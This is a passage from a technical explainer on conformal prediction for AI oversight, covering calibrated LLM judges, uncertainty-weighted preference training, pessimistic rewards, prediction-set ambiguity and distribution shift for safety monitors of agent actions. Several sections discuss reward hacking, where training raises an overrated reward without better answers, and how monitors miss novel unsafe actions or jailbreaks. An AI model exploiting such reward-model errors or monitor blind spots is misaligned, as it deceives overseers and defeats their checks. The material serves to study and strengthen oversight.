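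Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, tried to get better intervals by combining GPT-4o mini with two open-weight judges. The method averages the endpoints of the judges' intervals, giving more weight to judges with a better record, and then adjusts the result by a margin calibrated on separate cases. The combined intervals were close to the average of the three judges' intervals. When the judges rated consistency, their R2CCP intervals were 0.69, 0.69 and 0.61 wide, and the combined interval was 0.66 wide.

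The final adjustment should restore 90% coverage however badly the individual judges do. Yet on e-SNLI, another reasoning dataset, the combined CHR intervals covered only 71.4% of the ratings, about the same as the average judge. This contradicts the paper's theorem and suggests that the adjustment did not work as described. Rounding helped, but in Liu's figures for GPT-4o mini it raised CHR's coverage on DROP only from 69% to 79%.

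### Weighting the preference data

Judgements about which of two answers is better often become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a reward model on these judgements, and then train a language model to produce answers that get high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model. Both methods normally give every pair of answers the same weight.

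Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, give more weight to pairs whose answers seem reliable. In the main experiments, an answer has a low nonconformity score if the model often repeats it, or something similar, when asked the same question several times. Using 100 calibration cases, the method sets two thresholds, which give one prediction set with 50% coverage and one with 80%. The sets to which the two answers belong determine a weight u. The reward model's training loss for the pair is then

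−u log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the preferred answer and the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For DPO, the method multiplies the usual loss by u in the same way.

In tests with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, the weights raised the average score by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with ordinary training. GPT-4o gave these scores, and GPT-4 had helped label the preferences, so part of the gain could reflect biases that the two models share.

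The conformal guarantee applies only to the prediction sets, not to the individual answers in a set, the preference label or the trained model. The 80% set is more likely than the 50% set to contain a correct answer only because it is larger, and the answers it adds are less typical, yet the paper treats it as more reliable. The improvement in scores is therefore an experimental result that the theory does not predict.

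### Discounting uncertain rewards

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply the uncertainty later, when the language model learns from its rewards. They work with a training method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. An answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

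A_i = (r_i − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

One overrated answer can distort the advantages of every answer in its group. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer gets a reward of 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords gets 20, which raises the mean of the four rewards to 9. The long answer has an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training encourages the long answer and discourages the good one.

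Pan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of quantiles instead of a single number, and calibrate an interval from them. They treat the interval's width as a measure of noise, convert it into a variance n_i², and change the advantage to

A_i = [s² / (s² + n_i²)] × (r_i − μ)/s,

where s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. The wider an answer's interval, the smaller the factor in square brackets.

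Suppose the noise variance in the example is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others (these numbers are invented). The formula then reduces the overrated long answer's advantage from 1.66 to about 0.40. But it doesn't correct that answer's effect on the others. The good answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the mean still includes the long answer's inflated reward at full weight.

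The paper proves marginal coverage for the intervals under exchangeability. Its reweighting also requires each interval's width to reflect the uncertainty of that individual answer. The paper proves this only in the limit of large samples, and only if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and the distribution of rewards has a single peak.

In the experiments, each method predicted the scores in three preference datasets, and the researchers measured its errors on the half of the answers it was most certain about. The new method explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. In the abstract, the researchers also claim that the method reduces reward hacking, where training raises the reward without improving the answers. But the experiments only measure how well the reward model predicts existing scores, and the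 researchers leave broader tests of online training to future work.

### Why choosing the best answer undoes the guarantee

A coverage guarantee applies to an answer drawn in the same way as the calibration answers. Optimisation instead favours answers with high rewards, and an answer can have a high reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose that engineers calibrate a lower bound, a fixed distance below the reward, so that only 5% of answers are truly worse than their bound. A language model writes 64 answers to a prompt, with independent errors in their rewards, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that at least one of the 64 is overestimated beyond its bound is

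1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%,

and on average about three of them are.

Whether the winner is among those three depends on how much the answers really differ. If all 64 are equally good, the one with the largest overestimate wins, so the winner violates its bound 96% of the time. If true quality and the reward model's errors instead follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the winner violates its bound about half the time. If the standard deviation of quality is three times that of the errors, this falls to about 17%, still more than three times the nominal 5%. The guarantee still holds on average across the 64 answers, but the system uses only the winner.

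Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every update. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a reward model's scores diverged during training from those of a stronger model that stood in for human judgment. Training also changes the kind of answers the language model writes, so they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift of this kind could make their intervals less reliable.

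If the number of candidates is fixed, engineers can restore the guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by that number. With 64 candidates, each answer is allowed only a 0.05/64 chance, about 0.08%, of being overestimated by more than its bound allows. This requires at least 1,279 calibration answers instead of 19, and if the errors are normally distributed, it puts the bound about 3.2 standard deviations below the reward instead of 1.6. Covering a million answers from a training run this way would take about 20 million calibration answers.

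Calibrating on only the top-scoring answers is less wasteful. For each calibration prompt, engineers generate 64 answers, select the one with the highest reward, and ask people to rate only that one. The top-scoring answer to a new prompt is then exchangeable with those in the calibration set, just as whole runs were when calibrating live monitors. The guarantee holds only while the language model, the reward model and the number of candidates stay the same, so the method suits a deployed system that picks the best of 64 answers better than it suits training, which changes the language model.

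### Pessimistic rewards and their limits

Another remedy is to lower the reward of answers whose reward is uncertain before selecting one. The amount must differ between answers, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Engineers often train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They then take the models' mean score, their lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

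Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the predicted distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, but pays a price that grows with the distance between the two. The expected reward after the adversary's best move, with the price included, is

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

A larger β penalizes the adversary's changes more heavily and moves r̃ toward the mean reward. As β goes to zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ²/(2β).

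For example, suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 4 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 3.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives the answer a lower reward than any of the ten models did. The scores fall into two clusters, so a normal distribution fits them poorly.

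Pessimism is also a choice engineers have to make. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment without an adversary gives the same expression with the signs reversed, so uncertainty raises the reward. Training with that version would encourage the answers the reward model is most uncertain about.

The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not show how much reward hacking the formula would prevent. According to the paper, the penalty is useful only if the variance reflects real uncertainty. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Standard training also gives the same label to a pair of answers that people barely agree on and to one they nearly all agree on, which makes the reward models' uncertainty less accurate. Models trained on similar data can also share mistakes. If all the models overrate a long answer by the same amount, their variance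 is zero, and the formula leaves the answer's reward unchanged.

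## When does an ambiguous set mean that the case is ambiguous?

A monitor that ignores its input can still have 90% coverage. For example, it could return {safe, unsafe} for 90% of actions, picked at random, and the empty set for the other 10%. The ambiguous set always contains the true label and the empty set never does, so coverage is 90% both overall and for each individual action, regardless of the user or the true label. Yet the overseer learns nothing about an action from its set.

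Coverage alone doesn't make a set informative about its case. Before treating {safe, unsafe} as a sign that an action is ambiguous, an overseer needs evidence that the sets vary with the actions and an understanding of what makes them large.

### Four causes of a large set

A prediction set may contain several labels because informed people disagree about the case, the model lacks knowledge, the score is poor, or the coverage target is strict.

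Disagreement can remain even when everyone has all the facts. Two careful reviewers could read the same transcript and differ on whether "clean up the pull request" covers a force-push. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training doesn't remove it. It also limits how small the sets can be. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) gives a lower bound for K labels and an error rate α below one half:

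average set size ≥ exp(H − h(α) − α ln(K − 1)).

Here H is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the label remains once the input is known, and h(α) = −α ln α − (1−α) ln(1−α). The bound counts an empty set as one label. If every action were a coin toss between "safe" and "unsafe", H would be ln 2, and at α = 10% the sets would contain at least 1.44 labels on average. The real minimum in this example is 1.8 labels, because a singleton would be wrong half the time, so at most 20% of the sets could be singletons.

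A model's lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, can in principle be reduced. For example, the monitor may have seen too few similar cases in training. A related problem is that its input may omit something a reviewer would check, such as the user's earlier messages. Engineers can test for this by calibrating the monitor with and without those messages and comparing the average set sizes. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) prove that the reduction in set size lies between two measures of the information gained, apart from errors due to limited calibration data and an imperfect model.

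A poor score can leave out information that the model has. The driving monitors described earlier, for example, flagged far fewer harmless paths when the score came from the models' internal activations instead of their word probabilities. A stricter error target also enlarges sets, even when the model and the case stay the same. In the running example, the action with a 0.40 probability of being unsafe got {safe, unsafe} at a 10% error rate and {safe} at 20%.

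### Confident singletons on unfamiliar cases

Lack of knowledge can also produce a set that is too small. Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues point out in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) that an ordinary classifier outputs one probability distribution over the labels. That distribution can represent that the label is unpredictable, but not that the distribution itself may be wrong. A monitor that assigns a high probability to "safe" for a new kind of attack will therefore return {safe}.

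Because coverage is an average, the guarantee allows small, wrong sets for unfamiliar cases if such cases are rare. Bayesian neural networks, which combine the predictions of many versions of a model, are meant to show when a model is uncertain because a case is unfamiliar. But *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which such a network confidently misclassified some galaxies, including some whose shapes may have been unfamiliar. A small set is therefore no evidence that a case is familiar, and an overseer needs a separate test for novelty.

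### How the score shapes the set

Suppose a monitor sorts an agent's actions into four categories. For 60% of the actions, it gives one category a probability of 1 and is always right. The other 40% are difficult, and they all get the probabilities in this table, which are also exactly right (the numbers are invented):

| Label | Probability | Simple score | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55v |
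| Deletes data | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 + 0.25v |
| Leaks data | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.80 + 0.15v |
| Spends money | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 + 0.05v |

The simple score is 1 − p(y | x). With a 90% target and a large calibration set, its threshold is 0.75, because 92% of the true labels have a score of 0.75 or less. Each clear action gets a set containing only the correct label, and each difficult action gets the set {routine, deletes data}. Coverage is 100% for the clear actions but only 80% for the difficult ones.

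Adaptive prediction sets, which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in 2020, aim to even this out. The score of a label adds up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction v of its own:

s(x, y) = (sum of p(y′ | x) over all labels y′ more probable than y) + v p(y | x),

where v is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each case. When the probabilities are right, the true label's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the threshold for a 90% target is 0.90.

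For a difficult action, "routine" and "deletes data" always score below 0.90, so both are always in the set. "Leaks data" is included if 0.80 + 0.15v ≤ 0.90, which happens two-thirds of the time. "Spends money" is never included. Coverage is 0.55 + 0.25 + (2/3 × 0.15) = 90%. A clear action's only plausible label has a score of v, so the monitor returns the right singleton 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Coverage is now 90% for both kinds of action.

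With identical probabilities, the same difficult action thus gets two labels under one score and usually three under the other. The size of an adaptive set also depends partly on the random number. A two-label monitor that gives "safe" a probability of 0.60 would return {safe, unsafe} in 75% of draws and {safe} in the rest. In practice the probabilities are estimates, so adaptive sets don't guarantee equal coverage for every case. Javanmardi and colleagues note, however, that adaptive sets tend to spread coverage more evenly than sets built with other scores.

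### Methods that favour singletons

Any set with more than one label may need a human to look at it, so engineers may prefer fewer such sets to a smaller average size. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, derive a score from the objective

P(more than one label) + λ × (average number of labels).

When λ is very large, the method gives the same sets as the simple score. When λ is zero, it returns either the most probable label or every label, since a second label incurs the full penalty and further ones cost nothing. They tested the method on MMLU's four-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and a 95% target:

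| Method | Sets with more than one label | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 67.5% | 2.43 |
| Singleton-optimised, λ tuned | 58.7% | 2.48 |
| Singleton-optimised, λ = 0 | 54.4% | 2.63 |

The tuned version saves a human from looking at about 9% of the questions and makes the average set only slightly larger. But set size becomes a worse measure of ambiguity. When the model splits most of its probability between two answers, the set may now contain one answer, or three or four.

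The effect is clearest when λ is zero. All the errors then occur in the singletons, which make up 45.6% of the sets, so their error rate is 0.05/0.456, or about 11%. For a monitor with only two labels, the method changes nothing unless the simple score produces empty sets, because every other set contains either only the top label or both labels.

### When the true label is disputed

The coverage guarantee applies to the labels in the calibration set, which engineers often obtain by majority vote. If three of five reviewers call an action safe and two call it unsafe, the calibration set records only "safe".

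Labelling by majority vote can remove ambiguous sets from the output. Suppose reviewers agree on 80% of actions, and the true labels of those actions have scores near zero. On the other 20%, reviewers split 60 to 40 in favour of "safe", and the monitor correctly gives "safe" a probability of 0.60. With voted labels, each disputed action has a score of 0.40. At a 5% error rate the threshold is 0.40, so the monitor returns {safe} for every disputed action. If engineers instead draw each label at random from the reviewers' opinions, 8% of all calibration labels are "unsafe", with a score of 0.60. The threshold rises to 0.60, and the monitor returns {safe, unsafe} for every disputed action.

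Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in real data in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*. Dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for 1,949 cases of skin disease, with 419 possible conditions. The researchers turned these rankings into a probability for each condition and measured how much of the total probability each set contained. When they calibrated the sets on voted labels with a 73% target, the sets contained only 62% on average. In one example, a set calibrated this way left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that the dermatologists had listed as plausible.

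Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws m labels for each calibration case from the distribution of expert opinion. Each round of draws gives a p-value to each candidate label for a new case, and the set contains the labels whose average p-value is above α. With ten draws per case, the sets reached the 73% target on average, and their mean size rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The rounds reuse the same calibration cases, so the p-values depend on each other, and the probability that their average is at or below α can be as high as 2α. The proven coverage is therefore only 1 − 2α, or 46% for a 73% target. Using a single draw per case restores the full guarantee, but the threshold then depends heavily on that draw. Another version recovers nearly the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data to correct the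 averages. All versions guarantee coverage only of what the experts would have said, because nobody observed the patients' actual conditions.

### A test on radio galaxies

Walls and colleagues tested whether the size of these sets reflects human disagreement. Astronomers sort radio galaxies by the shape of their jets, which may fade with distance, end in bright spots, or fade on one side and end in a bright spot on the other. The dataset had 1,256 images with one label each. Eight astronomers added 4,641 more labels, bringing the average to 4.7 per image. The researchers trained a classifier, held out an eighth of the images for calibration and another eighth for testing, and drew 100 labels per calibration image.

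The correlation between set size and the entropy of the astronomers' labels was 0.30, so set size accounted for about 9% of the variation in disagreement. Walls and colleagues also cite Hagos and Lundström (2025), who tested eight models with three other conformal methods and found weak or very weak correlations on several datasets. Set size does seem to reflect difficulty to some extent, since *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were less accurate on cases with larger sets.

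The galaxy sets were also very sensitive to the coverage target. At 84% coverage almost all of them contained one label, but at 85% many contained two or three, and some went straight from one to three. An overseer who counted ambiguous galaxies by set size would have reached opposite conclusions at these two targets.

The human labels were part of the problem. Several astronomers said they chose the "bright spots" class whenever an image was too blurred to judge. Their labels for such images often agreed even though they were unsure, so the entropy was low for some of the most uncertain galaxies. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show how well set size would track a better measure of human uncertainty. Using "bright spots" for blurred images also gave many calibration images almost the same score, which may explain the jump between 84% and 85%.

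### Sets of probability distributions

Unlike a prediction set, which contains labels, a credal set contains every probability distribution over the possible labels that could plausibly describe the case. With two labels, the probability of "unsafe" determines the whole distribution, so a credal set is a range for that probability.

Suppose a monitor puts the probability that one action is unsafe between 0.48 and 0.52, and the probability for another between 0.05 and 0.95. Both actions would normally get the set {safe, unsafe}. The first is close to a coin toss, and more knowledge would hardly help. The monitor knows very little about the second, so an investigation might settle whether it is safe. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) describes this pattern in general terms. A larger credal set indicates less knowledge, and a set closer to an even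 split indicates a more ambiguous case.

Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measure both kinds of uncertainty. They measure ambiguity by the lowest entropy of any distribution in the set, and missing knowledge by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy. The narrow range has 0.999 bits of ambiguity and 0.001 bits of missing knowledge, while the wide range has 0.29 and 0.71. The figure of 0.29 is only a minimum, because the wide range also contains the even split, so the action's true ambiguity could be as high as 1 bit. Caprio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether uncertainty can be divided by subtraction in this way.

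To calibrate a credal set, engineers need a distribution of opinions for each calibration case. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier used 3,113 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. One of their nonconformity scores is the distance between the predicted distribution and the people's distribution, and the credal set contains every distribution within the calibrated distance of the prediction. On average across ten random splits, the sets contained the people's distribution at least as often as the target required.

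With two labels, this distance score gives every action a range that extends the same distance on either side of the predicted probability, unless the range runs into 0 or 1. An overseer therefore can't use the width to tell a familiar action from an unfamiliar one. The researchers also tested a model that predicts how uncertain its own distribution is, which lets the width vary from case to case. But the guarantee still holds only on average, so the model could be too confident on the unfamiliar cases.

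*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau and Zargarbashi, 2026) derives credal sets from conformal p-values, which avoids the need for many annotators. Two cases can have prediction sets of the same size even though the second label has a p-value of 0.55 in one and 0.11 in the other. In the paper's experiments, summaries of the credal sets often recovered information about the cases' relative uncertainty that set size had lost. These summaries can't contain more information than the p-values, so an overseer who already sees the p-values has the same evidence in a less convenient form.

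### Why no method can usefully cover every case

If a credal set is sure to contain the true distribution, it can give a guarantee for an individual case. In an example from Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then contains the true label for that case with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the credal set contains the true distribution, and a well-known theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

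Vovk proved a version of it in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman another in 2014, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts. Suppose that a method guarantees

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α

for essentially every input x, whatever the distribution of the data. Suppose also that no exact input has a positive probability of occurring, which is nearly true of long agent transcripts. In the form that Angelopoulos and colleagues give, the theorem then states that

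P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α for every input x and every label y.

When α is 10%, the method must include each label, however implausible, at least 90% of the time. For numerical predictions, this makes the expected length of the interval infinite.

The proof compares two worlds. Take any input x and any label y. The second world is the same as the first, except that inputs in a tiny region around x always have the label y. The region can be so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains no case from it. The method then has the same calibration data in both worlds and can't distinguish them. In the second world, y is the true label at x, so the method must include it with a probability of at least 1 − α. It must therefore do the same in the first world, whichever label y is.

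Summing these probabilities over the K labels shows that the sets must contain at least (1 − α)K labels on average. For two labels and a 90% target, this is 1.8 labels, which is the average size of the random monitor's sets. Without assumptions about the data, no method that guarantees coverage for every individual case can have smaller sets on average than that monitor. As *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) stresses, the theorem doesn't apply to marginal coverage, which conformal prediction can achieve with useful sets.

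### Coverage by group

A partial remedy is to guarantee coverage for groups of cases instead of individual ones. The engineers define the groups in advance by something the monitor can observe, such as the user's language or the tool the agent is calling. They calibrate a separate threshold on each group's cases, as they would for each label, so every group needs enough calibration cases.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that answer multiple-choice questions or abstain. When the mix of groups changed moderately between calibration and testing, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper's method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow groups defined by features such as subject and difficulty.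 It uses the threshold of the narrowest group that permits an answer, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials, but their acceptance rates were 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, one of these two models abstained on every question, and the other had a group slightly over the limit. Without the grouping by difficulty, violations on ARC Challenge were back at 11%, the same as with a single threshold.

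The default version calibrates broad groups on the questions left unanswered at the narrow-group level, and it uses the same data for both. Because of this reuse, the proven guarantee allows for an extra error. This extra error was below one percentage point on average but as high as 34 points in the worst case on ARC Challenge. The absence of violations is therefore a stronger result than the theory guarantees.

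Groups also can't isolate every kind of difficult case. An overseer might want a guarantee for actions where the user's consent is unclear, but the monitor would first have to recognise which actions those are.

### Checks an overseer can run

All of these checks need a fresh random sample of labelled cases not used in calibration. The simplest is to compute coverage separately for each set size. If large sets contain the true label less often than small ones, they are still too small for the difficult cases. Wang and colleagues report the largest gap between target and actual coverage in any size group. On ImageNet, with a 95% target and one of their image classifiers, this gap was 19.7 percentage points for the simple score and 3.9 points for their own method tuned for this check. The average set size rose from 2.3 to 3.4 labels.

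A small gap doesn't make the sets useful. With λ at zero, the gap was only 5 points, but a quarter of the sets contained all 1,000 categories. For a monitor with two labels, the check means measuring the error rate of the single-label sets.

Measuring coverage by group can reveal low coverage for a type of user or action that does not show up in the average. With 100 labelled cases in a group and coverage of 90%, the measurement has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between groups mean little. However, the random monitor would pass this check because it has 90% coverage in every group.

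To find out whether ambiguous sets correspond to ambiguous cases, the overseer has to compare them with human disagreement. Several reviewers label each sampled case independently, with all the relevant information and without seeing the monitor's output. For 500 actions, the result might be (again with invented numbers):

| Prediction set | Reviewers disagree | Reviewers agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
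| {safe, unsafe} | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| {safe} or {unsafe} | 30 | 370 | 400 |

Reviewers disagree on 20% of the actions with ambiguous sets and 7.5% of those with singletons, so an ambiguous set is some evidence of disagreement. With the random monitor, the rate would be about 10% for both kinds of set. But the reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 actions with ambiguous sets, which suggests that the ambiguity there comes from missing knowledge, a poor score or a strict target. Engineers can look for the cause by adding information to the input, trying another score, or relaxing the target on a copy of the monitor. An overseer who reviews only ambiguous sets would never see the 30 disputed actions with singletons.

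Such a table can mislead if annotators default to one class, as the astronomers did. Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how certain they are and weighting their labels accordingly. An action that all the reviewers call safe with low confidence would count as uncertain, even though they agree.

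## What happens to the guarantee when deployment differs from calibration?

The coverage guarantee requires deployment cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Researchers ensure this when they split one dataset at random, but an overseer cannot assume it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which another team built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Accuracy still fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. An overseer has less control over the data than that team did, because users, policies and agents all change.

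### Five kinds of shift

| What changes | Example | Does class-conditional coverage survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of input | Users start asking a coding agent to browse the web | Only if the scores for each true label keep the same distribution |
| The rate of harm | Unsafe actions rise from 1% to 10% of the traffic but look the same as before | Yes |
| The meaning of "unsafe" | A new policy forbids force-pushes that reviewers used to allow | No |
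| The model under watch | A new version of the agent makes different mistakes | Only if the scores for each true label keep the same distribution |
| Which cases get a label | Reviewers label only the actions that the monitor flagged | Only if the choice of cases is random within each true label |

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Under label shift, only the frequencies of the labels change.

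Class-conditional calibration sets each label's threshold using only that label's own cases. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, its coverage therefore holds under label shift, whatever the new label frequencies are. Marginal coverage can change with those frequencies. If unsafe actions rise from 1% to 10% of traffic, the marginal coverage of the monitor that always answers {safe} falls from 99% to 90%.

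The error rate of each verdict changes even when class-conditional coverage still holds. For the hypothetical monitor with 90% coverage for each label, the same rise in the share of harmful cases increases the share of {safe} verdicts that are wrong from 0.13% to 1.4%.

A guarantee on selective error, the error rate among accepted answers, can also fail when deployment differs from calibration. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests classifiers that may abstain, using CLINC, a collection of requests to a dialogue assistant, some of which fall outside what the assistant can do. When these out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were correct under the old threshold. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of the requests.

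New kinds of input can also break the guarantee. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers calibrated it with Learn then Test, accepting a 10% chance that an unlucky calibration set would let false alarms exceed their limit. The limit held in every certified run on tasks the monitor had seen, but in only 40% to 86% of runs on unseen tasks.

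A guarantee for one label requires only that cases with that label stay the same between calibration and deployment. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may give a different false alarm rate on real users' messages. A limit on missed jailbreaks would still hold despite this change in harmless prompts if engineers had calibrated it on jailbreaks and those had not changed too.

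An update to the watched model can change both its safe and unsafe actions. If the monitor reads the model's internal activations, even identical text may get a new score. Updating the monitor can also change the score of identical text, so Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new monitor and scoring a fresh calibration set with it before deploying it.

### How far the error rate can rise

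The total variation distance d measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

d = max over events A of |P_deployment(A) − P_calibration(A)|.

Take the event that a monitor's set misses the true label, with the threshold already fixed. By the definition of d, this event is at most d more probable in deployment than under the calibration distribution. Averaged over calibration sets, its probability under the calibration distribution is at most α. Hence

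P_deployment(true label not in the set) ≤ α + d.

The same argument applies to cases that share a true label, if d is the distance between the old and new cases with that label. Bista and colleagues state it for their email filter's false alarms.

Suppose an overseer calibrates on unsafe actions with α = 1%, and the unsafe actions in deployment are at a distance of d = 3% from them. The bound on the missed-detection rate rises from 1% to 4%, so the monitor may miss 400 of 10,000 unsafe actions on average instead of 100. The actual rate comes close to this bound if 3% of the unsafe actions are of a new kind that the monitor always misses and it misses 1% of the rest, which gives 0.97 × 1% + 3% = 3.97%. If the monitor always catches the new kind, the rate is only 0.97%. The bound covers both cases. Lowering α helps little, because α + d can't go below 3%.

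Whether a set misses the true label depends only on that label's score, so d can also be the distance between the old and new distributions of that score. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of cases, and it may be far smaller. If an agent's users switch to another programming language, every transcript changes, but the monitor's scores may be distributed much as before.

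### Why unlabelled data don't reveal the distance

The distance d compares inputs together with their labels, but an unlabelled log contains only inputs. If a new policy changes the label of 3% of actions from safe to unsafe, d is 3%, yet the log looks the same as before. Conversely, the inputs may change visibly while the scores of the true labels keep the same distribution.

The problem is worse when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of actions are unsafe, and a new kind of unsafe action completely replaces the old ones. The distribution of all logged actions shifts by only 1%, but the distribution of unsafe actions shifts by 100%, so the bound on missed detections guarantees nothing.

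An overseer with enough labelled deployment cases could measure the error rate directly and wouldn't need d, but otherwise has to assume a value for d. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an open question whether data can show that coverage is likely to hold in a particular case.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, engineers can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble deployment. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define the weight of an input x as the likelihood ratio

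w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration),

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous inputs. Let W be the total weight of the n calibration cases. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the share

w(xᵢ) / (W + w(x)),

and the new case gets the share w(x) / (W + w(x)), which the method places at an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, reach 1 − α. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

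In the ordinary proof, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so using the weighted quantile restores coverage of at least 1 − α.

To return to the 19 calibration actions, suppose that 20% of the agent's actions used a web browser when engineers collected them, and the other 80% were shell commands. In deployment, half of the actions use the browser, but each kind of action is otherwise the same as before. The ratios are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for web actions and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for commands. Only their proportions matter, so the weights can be 4 and 1. Suppose the calibration set has four web actions, which the monitor found relatively hard:

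| Score of the true label | Kind of action | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.27 (13 cases) | Command | 1 each | 13 |
| 0.33 | Web | 4 | 17 |
| 0.41 | Command | 1 | 18 |
| 0.48 | Web | 4 | 22 |
| 0.56 | Command | 1 | 23 |
| 0.64 | Web | 4 | 27 |
| 0.91 | Web | 4 | 31 |

Without weights, the threshold for a 20% error rate is 0.48. With weights, a new command brings the total weight to 32, and 80% of that is 25.6, so the threshold is 0.64. A new web action brings the total weight to 35, and 80% of that is 28, so the threshold is 0.91. A command with a 0.40 probability of being unsafe gets {safe} without weights and {safe, unsafe} with them. At a 10% error rate, the running total for a web action must reach 31.5. The calibration cases add up to only 31, so the threshold is infinite and every web action gets both labels.

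Uneven weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here n̂ = 31²/79, or about 12 cases instead of 19. Long-run coverage therefore varies more between calibration sets.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. Ordinary intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of test cases on average. After the researchers resampled the test cases to create a covariate shift, coverage fell to 82.2%. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8% but varied more between trials. The ordinary method's coverage varied by about the same amount on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration cases, so the smaller effective sample size explains the extra variation.

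Besides covariate shift, the guarantee requires that the engineers know the likelihood ratios up to a constant factor, and that the inputs overlap, meaning every kind of input in deployment had some chance of appearing in calibration. If the agent gets a new tool, no calibration case resembles the actions it takes with that tool, so weighting the calibration cases cannot restore the guarantee.

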